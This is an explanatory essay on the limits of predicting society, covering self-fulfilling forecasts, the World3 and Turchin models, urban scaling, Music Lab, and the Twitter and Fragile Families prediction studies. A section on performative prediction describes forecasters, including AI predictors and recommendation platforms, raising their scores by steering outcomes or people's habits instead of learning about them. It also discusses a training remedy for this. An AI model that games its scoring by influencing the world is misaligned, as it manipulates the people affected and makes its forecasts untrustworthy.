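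A medical model could behave like the election with no right forecast. Suppose some patients have a 40% risk of heart disease without treatment and 20% with it, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. If the model predicts 40%, doctors treat the patients and only 20% fall ill. If engineers retrain the model on these results, it predicts 20%, doctors stop treating the patients, and 40% fall ill. No prediction can come true here, but predicting 40% is far more useful than predicting 20%, because it leads doctors to prevent half the cases.

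*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that randomness can get around such jumps. The forecaster makes many predictions in turn and adjusts its rule after each result so that the errors tend to cancel. For each new case, it picks one of its past rules at random. However people react, the average error shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* rounds. The errors can also cancel within many groups of cases, such as age groups.

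Forecasts can be right on average even when every one of them is wrong. In the election with no right forecast, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 49.9% or 50.1%. Over many such elections, the forecasts and the results would both average 50%, but every forecast would miss by 2.1 points and predict the wrong winner.

Perdomo also proves that a forecast can pass every test of this kind and explain none of the variance in what happens. For example, if an event's chance always equals the announced forecast, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time, but predicts no better than a coin toss. Always saying 100% would make every forecast correct.

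### Better scores through influence

The last example shows that a forecaster can become more accurate by changing the world instead of learning about it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first route *steering* and the second *learning*. Both can improve a forecaster's score under the usual scoring rules.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a self-fulfilling forecast by moving an event's chance part of the way towards the announced chance. Suppose the chance starts at 60% and moves halfway. Announcing 60% leaves it unchanged and gives an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, where lower is better. Announcing 100% raises it to 80% and gives an expected score of (1 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20. The forecaster therefore does best by announcing 100%, which is 20 points above the resulting chance. The same announcement would have an expected score of 0.40 if the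 chance had stayed at 60%, so the advantage comes entirely from the forecast's effect on the event.

The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in that case can reward a forecast that isn't self-consistent once forecasts have influence. This can happen even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists and the world dampens the forecaster's influence.

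*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a partial remedy for AI predictors. The training procedure calculates each update as if the forecast had no effect on the event's probability, so the predictor isn't rewarded for changing that probability. In the example above, the predictor would settle on 60%. The remedy doesn't determine which forecast to choose when several are self-consistent, as they may be for a bank that fails only if depositors expect it to.

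### Keeping silent, publishing and acting

A predictor that keeps its forecasts secret avoids these problems. Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts *private* and concluded that the main difficulty in predicting society is getting the private forecast right. A more intelligent predictor can do this better by finding better rules and making better use of data, but chaos and missing measurements still limit it. Secrecy isn't enough, however, if someone acts on the forecast. A fund that trades on a secret price forecast moves the price, and other traders may react to its trades.

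A predictor that publishes its forecast must also predict how people will react to it. A superintelligence might do this much better than people can, by estimating who will hear the forecast, who will believe it and what they will do. It might find a number that would still be correct after publication on the first attempt, if such a number exists. Otherwise even a superintelligence can't give an exact forecast that comes true, though a vaguer one may still succeed. In the election with no right number, a forecast that the candidate will get between 47% and 53% is true whether the result is 48% or 52%.

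When people do what they expect others to do, publishing a forecast can let the predictor choose the outcome. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and uses bank runs as an example. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible. A trusted superintelligence could then announce that a bank will survive or that it will fail and be right either way, so if it aimed only to be accurate, it would have no reason to prefer announcing that the bank will survive.

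A predictor that acts on its predictions has even more control. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. The platform could also improve its predictions by pushing people towards more predictable habits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term *performative power* for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. More intelligence could increase this power, although Wolpert's theorems also rule out a device that can reliably bring about any outcome we specify. A long record of correct predictions from such a system would be weak evidence of foresight unless someone had checked what people do without its influence.

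## World models and historical cycles: compact rules tried on society

Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who became a professor of management at MIT, believed that a few dozen equations could reproduce the main behaviour of a company, a city or the whole world. His method, system dynamics, describes a society through stocks, flows and feedback. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as a population. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves the stock, such as births or deaths per year. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows, often through other stocks.

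### One loop, with and without a delay

Suppose a valley can feed 1,000 people and 200 live there. With plenty of food the population would double every generation, but growth slows as the valley fills. If *P* is the population, births minus deaths in one generation come to

*P* × (1 − *P*/1,000).

This loop contains two feedbacks. A larger population has more children, which speeds growth, but it also crowds the valley, which slows growth.

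Now suppose growth depends on how crowded the valley was one generation earlier, because overworked soil takes that long to fail. We then put the previous generation's population inside the brackets. If that population was also 200 at the start, the two versions run as follows.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 200 | 360 | 590 | 832 | 972 | 999 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
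| Delay of one generation | 200 | 360 | 648 | 1,063 | 1,437 | 1,347 | 758 | 496 |

Without the delay, the population settles at what the valley can feed. The delay makes it overshoot that level by more than 40% and then fall by about two-thirds, which few people would guess from the formula.

### Forrester's case for explicit models

Forrester (1971) made this weakness of intuition central to his argument in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*. He pointed out that nobody can choose to do without a model. A legislator who votes for a housing programme relies on a mental picture of how cities work. The picture is vague, shifts during a conversation, and rests on assumptions that colleagues may not share. Building a computer model requires writing down each assumption, so people can dispute it.

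Forrester thought people usually understand the parts of a system well, including what each person in it is trying to do, but misjudge how the parts behave together. When he built a model from someone's own assumptions, it usually behaved differently than they expected.

Forrester's model of a city led him to conclusions that many people disliked. In the model, cheap housing attracts poor people until they far outnumber the jobs, and it occupies land that employers could use. Job creation, training, federal subsidies and low-cost housing were all useless or harmful in the simulation. In *Limits to Simulated Growth*, Recht (2026) remarks that a dispassionate observer might think the simulation simply matched Forrester's politics. He also says that the predictions about urban decay failed, but gives no figures.

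Forrester was right that a computer traces the consequences of assumptions better than a person does, but this only shows what follows if the assumptions are true. He held that a shortage of data was not the main problem, while the economist William Nordhaus attacked the method in 1973 for measuring without data. For example, Forrester assumed in his world model that the death rate would double if pollution reached 20 times its 1970 level and rise tenfold at 60 times, though nobody had ever observed a world with that much pollution.

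In the model's basic run, the quality of life peaked in the 1950s and had fallen far enough by 2020 to stop population growth. The actual world population passed eight billion in 2022 and is still growing.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by a team at MIT under Dennis Meadows, expanded Forrester's work into a model called World3. The model tracks population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. Its best-known scenario, the "standard run", adds no new policies or technologies. As resources become scarce, industry must spend more of its capital on extracting them, which leaves less for farming, services and new factories. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*, resources in this scenario run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population fall steeply.

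Meadows and his colleagues then made the assumptions more generous, a step at a time.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Scarce resources |
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts their use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, once farmland runs out |
| The same, with twice the yield per hectare | Pollution again |

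Perfect voluntary birth control, tried in place of the higher yields, delayed the food crisis by only a decade or two.

Meadows and colleagues wrote that these were predictions only "in the most limited sense of the word". They compared the model to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will slow down, turn and fall, without knowing how high it will go. This comparison makes the model seem better supported than it was, because nobody had watched a world economy reach its limits, while people have watched countless balls fall.

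The repeated collapses may also reflect the equations more than the world. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the scenarios' design makes every growth-based path, capitalist or socialist, end in collapse. The economist Robert Solow objected in 1973 that scarcity raises prices, which push people to find substitutes. The modellers replied that their optimistic scenarios already assumed much faster technical progress than in the past. This answers the charge that they ignored technology, but the scenarios still depend on guesses about the cost and timing of that progress.

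### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner compared World3 with real data three times between 2008 and 2014, and each time the standard run fitted best. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios from a revised version of the model with data on ten variables and counted how often each came closest, allowing ties. The standard run came closest only 4 times, compared with 7 for a scenario with very rapid technical progress, 6 for one with doubled resources, and 3 for one in which society deliberately stops growing.

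Most of the levels in the scenarios were within 20% of the data. But Herrington notes that the scenarios often hardly differ before 2020, so the data couldn't show whether the world was heading for a collapse, a gentle decline or stability. The modellers had also refitted World3 to two decades of new data in the early 1990s, so only the later years tested its forecasts. Neither of Herrington's measures of accuracy compares the model with a simple continuation of earlier trends, which might have done as well. The rates of change fitted much worse than the levels. Over the last five years compared, food per person moved in the opposite direction from all four scenarios, although the observed change was small.

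*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit the past 50 years. The overall error fell by 18%, and the model still predicted a collapse between 2024 and 2030. Some of the new values are hard to believe. The time needed to develop urban land fell from ten years to about six months. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. With so many adjustable parameters, the better fit is only weak evidence that the model's forecast is right.

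Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing. Nearly three years into their window, no worldwide collapse has begun. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, uses motor vehicles as a stand-in for the whole economy and expects the world's population to start falling around 2030, a forecast that can soon be checked.

Recht writes that the doom of *The Limits to Growth* did not happen. That is fair for Forrester's date of 2020, but it is too early to say for the standard run, whose steepest declines are still to come. Recht makes a stronger point, taken from the historian Kevin Baker, that people who can change a model's settings and watch different futures unfold may come to believe in the simulation without ever checking it. He sees the same temptation today in simulated populations.

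### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Peter Turchin, who studied animal populations before he turned to history, has made a bolder attempt. In *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics* he acknowledges Asimov's influence, but notes that Asimov wrote before the discovery of mathematical chaos. Turchin builds on the sociologist Jack Goldstone's structural-demographic theory and doesn't try to predict particular events. The theory compares revolutions to earthquakes because pressure builds slowly and may be measurable, but the trigger is very hard to predict.

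Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the formula. The pressure, Ψ, is the product of three factors:

- Popular discontent is (1/*w*) × the share of people living in cities × the share aged 20 to 29, where *w* is the typical wage divided by GDP per person.
- Competition within the elite is (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*). Here *e* is the elite's share of the population, *ε* is the average elite income divided by GDP per person, and *s* is the number of government jobs per person.
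- Weakness of the state is the national debt divided by GDP, times the share of people who distrust the government.

Low wages drive the first two factors. When wages lag behind the economy, more of the output goes to the people at the top, and more people join them. The elite's share changes at the rate

d*e*/d*t* = *μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*,

where *w*₀ is the relative wage at which the elite neither grows nor shrinks and *μ*₀ sets the speed. The newcomers compete for a limited number of powerful posts, and some of those who lose out turn against the system. They also divide the elite's income among more people. If λ is the share of the population that works, *ε* equals (1 − λ*w*)/*e*, and the second factor becomes *e*²/[*s*(1 − λ*w*)]. With wages and posts unchanged, an elite twice as large therefore quadruples it.

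In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Turchin predicted that America and western Europe would probably become less stable over the following ten years. He had a second reason to expect trouble around 2020. In *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (2012), he analysed 1,590 riots, lynchings and other violent political events and found a very long wave and a shorter cycle. The shorter cycle had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak was due about 2020.

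To test the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev used a published database to count riots and anti-government demonstrations of about 100 or more people. Both had been falling or rare in America for decades, but rose about tenfold after 2010. Britain, France, Italy and Spain had seen similar rises by 2018, when the data ended. The protests of 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 were consistent with this trend.

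Turchin deserves credit for predicting rising instability when the trend was downward, but his success may be only modest evidence for his theory. Suppose the theory gave a 90% chance of a rise, while someone with no theory would have said 50%. The success then multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which would raise a reader's confidence in it from 50% to about 64%. Since unrest was already close to its lowest level, a forecaster with no theory might reasonably have put the chance of a rise above 50%, which would make the gain smaller.

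The predicted outcome was also vague. Goldstone developed the theory to explain revolutions and civil wars, but Turchin and Korotayev left revolutions out because they are too rare in rich democracies to analyse. Most of the events they counted after 2010 were peaceful demonstrations, which outnumbered riots by five to one in the United States. In the 1960s, riots had been more common than demonstrations. The theory would have faced a much harder test if the 2010 forecast had specified what to measure and how much it would rise. Turchin and Korotayev checked their database against another only up to 2010, so the check can't show whether better news coverage inflated the later counts.

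The choice of variables was flexible too. Turchin could have included household debt, for example, or measured trust differently. He published the details of the American model in 2013, so readers of the 2010 letter could not know which choices he had already fixed.

History also supplies few independent cases. The long wave lasts two or three centuries, so the American record covers about one. The evidence for the shorter cycle is three peaks, and a fourth expected around 1820 is missing. Turchin and Korotayev suggest that good conditions suppressed it. This may be right, but a theory that can explain both a peak and its absence is harder to refute. They list about twenty cases that researchers have studied, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring. Nearly all ended in crisis, and a fair test also needs many cases where pressure rose and no crisis followed. They concede that modern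 countries are not independent of one another. The simultaneous rise across the West could have had a common cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media.

More data won't always be available, because much of it was never recorded. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *Fireside Friday* (2021), doubts that pooling many poorly recorded details will produce general laws of history. A superintelligence could extract more from the surviving records than Turchin can, but it couldn't go back and record what Roman farmers earned. New forecasts are a better source of evidence. Orlandi and Turchin's 2025 study applies the theory to Japan and runs to 2050.

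### Cities, trade and distance

Compact rules have a much better record on narrower questions. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared American metropolitan areas and found that the total wages *W* paid in an area follow its population *N* closely:

*W* = *aN*¹·¹²,

where *a* is a constant. Doubling the population multiplies total wages by 2¹·¹², or about 2.17, so wages per person are about 9% higher in an area twice as large. Across 361 areas the formula had an R² of 0.96 on a logarithmic scale. Facilities such as petrol stations grow more slowly than population, with an exponent of about 0.77, because people in large cities share them more.

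Most of that high R² comes from the fact that ten million people earn more in total than a hundred thousand. Predicting wages per person removes this effect. With an exponent of 1.12 and an R² of 0.96, the unexplained variance is about 5.2% of the variance in log population. The extra 0.12 in the exponent explains an amount equal to 0.12², or about 1.4%, of that same variance. The R² for wages per person is therefore 1.4/(1.4 + 5.2), or roughly 0.2. The formula gives the average advantage of size quite well, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variance in wages per person between cities unexplained.

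The formula also doesn't predict what will happen to any particular city. It takes population as given, so no one could have used it in 1950 to foresee that Detroit would lose nearly two-thirds of its residents over the next 70 years. Even if we knew a city's future population, the city might not follow the curve. In a 2018 paper, Jules Depersin and Marc Barthelemy examined three decades of traffic delays in about a hundred American cities and found that individual cities did not move along the curve that fits all of them at one moment.

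Trade follows a similar rule, which economists call the gravity model because it resembles Newton's law. Trade between two countries is roughly proportional to the size of each economy and falls with the distance between them. In 2008, Anne-Célia Disdier and Keith Head averaged 1,467 published estimates and found that trade is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power of about 0.9, so doubling the distance nearly halves trade. The same kind of formula describes travel between cities. But a formula based only on size and distance leaves out war and sanctions, which cut deeply into trade between Russia and Germany in 2022.

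These rules work partly because they deal with hundreds or thousands of cases at a time, while World3 has data from only one world, and partly because physical limits leave people less room to vary. Frey notes in *How Asimov was right and wrong about social prediction* that a parcel's estimated arrival time is often more reliable than the weather forecast for the same day, because a truck can only go so fast or so slow. Frey concludes that successful prediction depends less on the number of people than on the type of behaviour. Models do very well at adding up votes or guesses, sometimes well at networks and crowds, and much worse at institutions.

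### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no improvement in models or data could make the course of history predictable. His argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has three main steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, no scientific method can predict the future course of human history.

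The second step is the important one. Anyone who predicts the full content of a discovery has already made it, so, in Popper's words, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In 1900 nobody could have forecast the effect of nuclear weapons on diplomacy without first working out a good deal of nuclear physics. Popper also applied the argument to machines, holding that no calculating machine can predict its own future results.

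Popper accepted that this argument leaves many social predictions possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions. The number of births next year depends little on discoveries not yet made. The effects of discoveries can also be easier to predict than their content. In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used records of 53 technologies to test a simple rule, that a technology's cost keeps falling at its past average rate with random ups and downs. The rule gave realistic estimates of how far off its forecasts would be, and it can be used without knowing what engineers will invent.

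A superintelligence could weaken Popper's argument further. If it already understood some physics that people had not yet discovered, it could estimate when they would discover it and how they would use it. The argument would still apply to the machine's own later discoveries, which might by then affect history more than human ones. The machine might therefore be much better at forecasting a society it left alone than one it was helping to run.

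### Greene on concepts

Catherine Greene, in Daily Philosophy's *Asimov’s Psychohistory*, thinks the deeper problem is the words we use to describe society. She accepts that greater computing power might one day handle complexity, and even people's reactions to forecasts. She also says that social laws depend on hidden conditions. For example, political scientists generally agree that democracies don't go to war with one another, but they disagree about why, so nobody can list what must stay the same for the rule to hold. Better models might solve this problem too.

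Concepts are harder to fix. A physicist can define gold by its atomic structure, but "poverty" covers a cluster of features, such as hunger, low income and poor housing, none of them essential. Suppose a forecaster predicts that poverty will disappear within 100 years. By then everyone may have good food, housing and schooling, but some people may lack a technology they need to use a bank or a public service. People could then disagree about whether the forecast came true. Similarly, scholars still argue about whether the Bolsheviks' seizure of power in Russia was a revolution or a coup.

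The natural sciences have vague concepts too. Greene points out that biologists disagree about what a species is, yet biology makes plenty of successful predictions. She advises forecasters to choose things that are easy to measure, such as population. Turchin and Korotayev did this when they counted riots of more than 100 people, though a count of riots is not the same thing as the breakdown of a society. Even the definition of a city can affect results. In 2015 Elsa Arcaute and colleagues redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many ways and found that the exponents for some quantities depended on the boundaries chosen.

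Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by asking whether a particular database will record a revolution by a certain date, rather than whether a country will have one. A superintelligence could also predict hundreds of separate measures, including wages, deaths, arrests and changes of government, and let people argue about what to call the result. Greene's objection would then apply only to the label. The objection is stronger for a forecast a century ahead, because the forecaster must also choose today which measures people will care about then. A definition of poverty written in 1926, for example, would not have mentioned access to the internet.

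## Hit songs and individual lives: measuring the ceiling

When a forecast about society fails, the cause may be a poor theory, missing data or chance. A superintelligence could improve the theory and perhaps collect more data, but it could not remove chance. Several teams of social scientists have tried to measure a predictability ceiling, the best accuracy that any method could reach from a given set of information.

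### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. Sales figures can't show whether they misjudged it or it got lucky, because the book came out only once. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) imagine rerunning history several times from the day of publication. If the book became a hit every time, its success probably came from the book itself, but if it sometimes flopped, luck played a part.

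Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a small market in which they could do this. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by bands so obscure that neither a student-radio DJ nor a pop music editor recognised any of them. The 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. The site randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

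The eight worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and similar audiences, so neither a song's quality nor the public's general taste could explain its doing well in one world and badly in another. But any two groups of about 700 people will differ a little even if nobody sees what others choose. To measure that difference, the researchers made the independent group twice as large as a world, split it in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

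In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world showed a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

| | Random grid | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
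| Inequality of downloads in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The last row gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. Success was also less predictable, because a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between halves of the independent group. Unpredictability was about 50% greater with the ranked list than with the grid, although the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

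Quality still mattered. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A forecaster could therefore have predicted a song's average success over many histories quite well, but a real record company gets only one history.

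Imitation can turn small accidents into large differences, as in a process that the mathematician George Pólya studied. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each newcomer picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. If the first newcomer picks song A, the second picks it with a probability of two-thirds. The shares eventually settle, but song A is equally likely to end up with any share between 0 and 100%. If 700 newcomers tossed coins to choose instead, its share would typically be within about 2 points of 50%. Here the crowd itself produces the shared influence, whereas the voters in the earlier calculation about correlated crowds all reacted to outside news.

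Most of the luck comes early in this process. Once the two songs have about 100 downloads between them, song A's final share will typically be within 5 percentage points of its current one. False information can have an effect similar to early luck. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

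Imitation matters less when people explore more. In a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people, an older and more international group than before. Those who could see the download counts each played about twice as many songs as in the earlier experiments, and success seemed more predictable, perhaps because good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have inherent limits on predictability, however much skill or information a forecaster has. Their experiment shows only that knowing the songs and the public's general taste isn't enough to predict the hits, though a record company rarely knows more than that. The worlds contained different people, who arrived in different orders. A forecaster who knew every visitor's tastes and time of arrival might have predicted which songs would take off in each world, but nobody tested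 this.

### Twitter with perfect knowledge

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, looked for a ceiling on prediction in a much larger setting, Twitter. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and tried to predict how often other users would retweet each one, using only information available before it was posted. Data from a tweet's first few hours would have made prediction much easier, but someone deciding what to write doesn't have that data yet.

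| Information used | Explained variance (R²) |
|---|---|
| Content of the tweet and past success of the link | below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the author, such as number of followers | almost 0.2 |
| The same, plus the author's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Adding a post's content to the facts about its author barely improved the forecasts. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining error is due to chance. This is weak evidence, because they described content with crude labels, such as the website and the topic. A modern language model could read each post and might find something those labels missed.

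They measured the role of chance more directly in a simulation. They built an artificial network of 7 million users in which each person who shared a post had a fixed probability of passing it on to each neighbour. They simulated 8 billion posts, with 1,000 runs for each combination of author and infectiousness (the average number of new people each sharer reaches). Only chance can make those 1,000 runs differ, so the variance among them is the error that remains for a forecaster who knows the post's author and exact infectiousness.

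When every post was equally infectious, at a level that matched real Twitter, this forecaster achieved an R² of 0.93, because posts differed mainly in how many followers their author had. But when infectiousness averaged 0.2 and varied by just 15% between posts, the R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster was still given each post's exact infectiousness.

Variety makes prediction harder even when the forecaster can see it, probably because more infectious posts spread both further and more erratically. In a simple model where each sharer reaches a Poisson-distributed number of new people, with mean *R*, a post reaches 1/(1 − *R*) people on average, including its author, with a variance of *R*/(1 − *R*)³. If *R* is 0.2, the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.6. If *R* is 0.8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 10.

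Real forecasters must also estimate how infectious a post is. In one set of simulations, increasing the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% reduced the R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

These ceilings depend on what counts as perfect knowledge. Martin and colleagues built chance into their model by having each user pass on a post at random, but a real user may share a post because she happens to be online and cares about the subject. A superintelligence that knew this about millions of users could predict better than the simulated ceiling, though it would need far more data than even Twitter holds.

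### 160 teams and 4,242 families

The best-known test on individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study of families who had a child in a large American city around the year 2000. For each of 4,242 families, the organisers supplied 12,942 variables covering the years from birth to age nine, from interviews with parents, teachers and children, tests and home visits. Researchers in 160 teams then tried to predict six outcomes at age 15:

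- the child's school grades;
- the child's grit, or perseverance;
- whether the family had been evicted;
- how much material hardship it had suffered;
- whether the child's main carer had lost a job;
- whether the carer had taken part in job training.

The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and scored the teams on families whose outcomes they had withheld. A team therefore couldn't do well by memorising its data or choosing a test that suited its model.

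The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. For grades it was 0.19, and since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9, the typical error was only 10% smaller than if the team had guessed the average grade for every child.

The winners were also only slightly better than a simple four-variable benchmark, which beat many of the teams. Its variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

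Although the teams used many different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. They tended to be wrong about the same people, especially children with unusually high or low grades and families that had been through an event such as eviction. This suggests that a cleverer method would have predicted only slightly better from the same data. It doesn't rule out better predictions from the same measurements on more families, because the teams had only 2,121 to learn from. Nor does it show that averages over thousands of children are hard to predict.

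### What the survey missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why the best model had failed. They divide its average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

Suppose that children with identical survey records are equally likely to end up with a grade average of 2.0 or 4.0. The best prediction for all of them is 3.0, which gives an average squared error of 1. This error is irreducible because nothing in the records separates the children who will get 2.0 from those who will get 4.0. If a model predicts 2.5 instead, the average squared error rises to 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error. Better methods or data on more families could remove the learning error, but lowering the error below 1 would require different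 information about the children.

The researchers deliberately chose many children whose grades the model had predicted badly. The person leading each interview didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades. The grades ran from 1.00 to 4.00.

- The model predicted 3.15 for Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended school online and had spent that one term in the basement, often playing video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.
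- It predicted 3.04 for Lola, who reported 3.75. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had helped her into a better school. The survey had not recorded this support.
- It predicted 2.71 for Hennessey, who reported 1.25. At nine she had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, which failed to capture how violent their relationship was.

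Another child, Bella, had a happy early childhood and began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly. He died after she was nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded his death.

These stories are plausible, but the families told them after the fact. Many children who lose a parent don't drop out of school as Bella eventually did. Lundberg and colleagues didn't estimate how much of the total error came from each cause. The important facts also differed from child to child, so they didn't find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

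Collecting more data may therefore help less than expected. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that surveying more families reduces learning error but not irreducible error, while asking more questions reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairwise interactions, a model would have 500,500 effects to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be normal for surveys of this kind, except for very short forecasts and outcomes that closely follow their own past values.

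### Denmark's registers

A much larger data set might overcome this problem. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, used Danish government records of work, income, addresses and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015. They turned each event into a short "sentence" in an artificial language, so each life became a text, and trained a transformer called life2vec on millions of these texts. It learned, for example, to order 100 levels of income correctly without being given their meanings.

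The main task was to predict which middle-aged people would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. The model, life2vec, scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That was about 11% better than the alternatives, which included life tables and other neural networks. The model also predicted answers to four personality questions better than guessing. Savcisens and colleagues conclude that "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible" with detailed data, and contrast this with the Fragile Families Challenge.

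The two results are closer than they look, because they are on different scales. Life2vec's score of 0.41 is a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, here about 0.17, which is close to the 0.19 for school grades. This comparison is rough, because the researchers adjusted the score for people with unknown outcomes and because death and grades are very different things to predict. But it gives no sign that life2vec exceeded a ceiling on prediction.

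Reports that life2vec was 78% accurate also need careful interpretation. Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* quotes Salganik's view that its accuracy is hard to judge because nothing quite comparable exists. The 78% comes from a test weighted to contain equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Suppose instead that 2% of a population will die within four years, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. Among 100,000 people, it would flag 1,560 who die and 21,560 who survive. Only about 7% of the people flagged would die. That is more than three times the average risk, which could be useful to a health service, but the model would still be far from identifying who will die.

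The model's failures resemble those in the American interviews. Of the five deaths closest to the group with the lowest risk predicted by life2vec, two were accidents, two were cancers and one was a heart attack. A better medical scan might have revealed a tumour in advance, but not an accident.

### Does a low score show a low ceiling?

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, treats the Fragile Families result as a sign of lasting limits on AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he compares AI to the central planners of the 20th century, who could never collect enough information to run an economy well. He argues that human lives depend on a vast number of interacting causes, and that social influence makes them even harder to predict. Whether two people fall in love, for instance, may depend on their childhoods and on that morning's weather.

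The published results compared the Challenge's models with the four-variable benchmark, which itself did better than guessing the average. So the complex models' failure to beat this simple one doesn't show that nothing is predictable. The Regulatory Review instead reports that the Challenge's models did "only slightly better" than chance.

Sunstein concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might succeed, and that a powerful system could give accurate probabilities even when it couldn't predict the outcome. His argument is therefore mainly about what data people can collect. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, makes the stronger claim that complex behaviour can't be predicted precisely, even in principle. None of the experiments here could establish that, because each tested only particular kinds of information.

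In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to the whole idea of measuring a ceiling. They argue that "irreducible" error is irreducible only for a given set of information. Better measurements of the inputs, better measurements of the outcome and a better model could each reduce it. Any error left after all these improvements would be true randomness, but nobody can know when that point has been reached. They point to newer work with government records and children's essays about themselves, which has begun to predict some outcomes much more accurately than surveys did.

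A coin toss, one of Sunstein's examples of something AI can't predict, supports their point. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands the same way every time. Someone who controls the launch can therefore predict a toss that is unpredictable to someone who sees only the coin.

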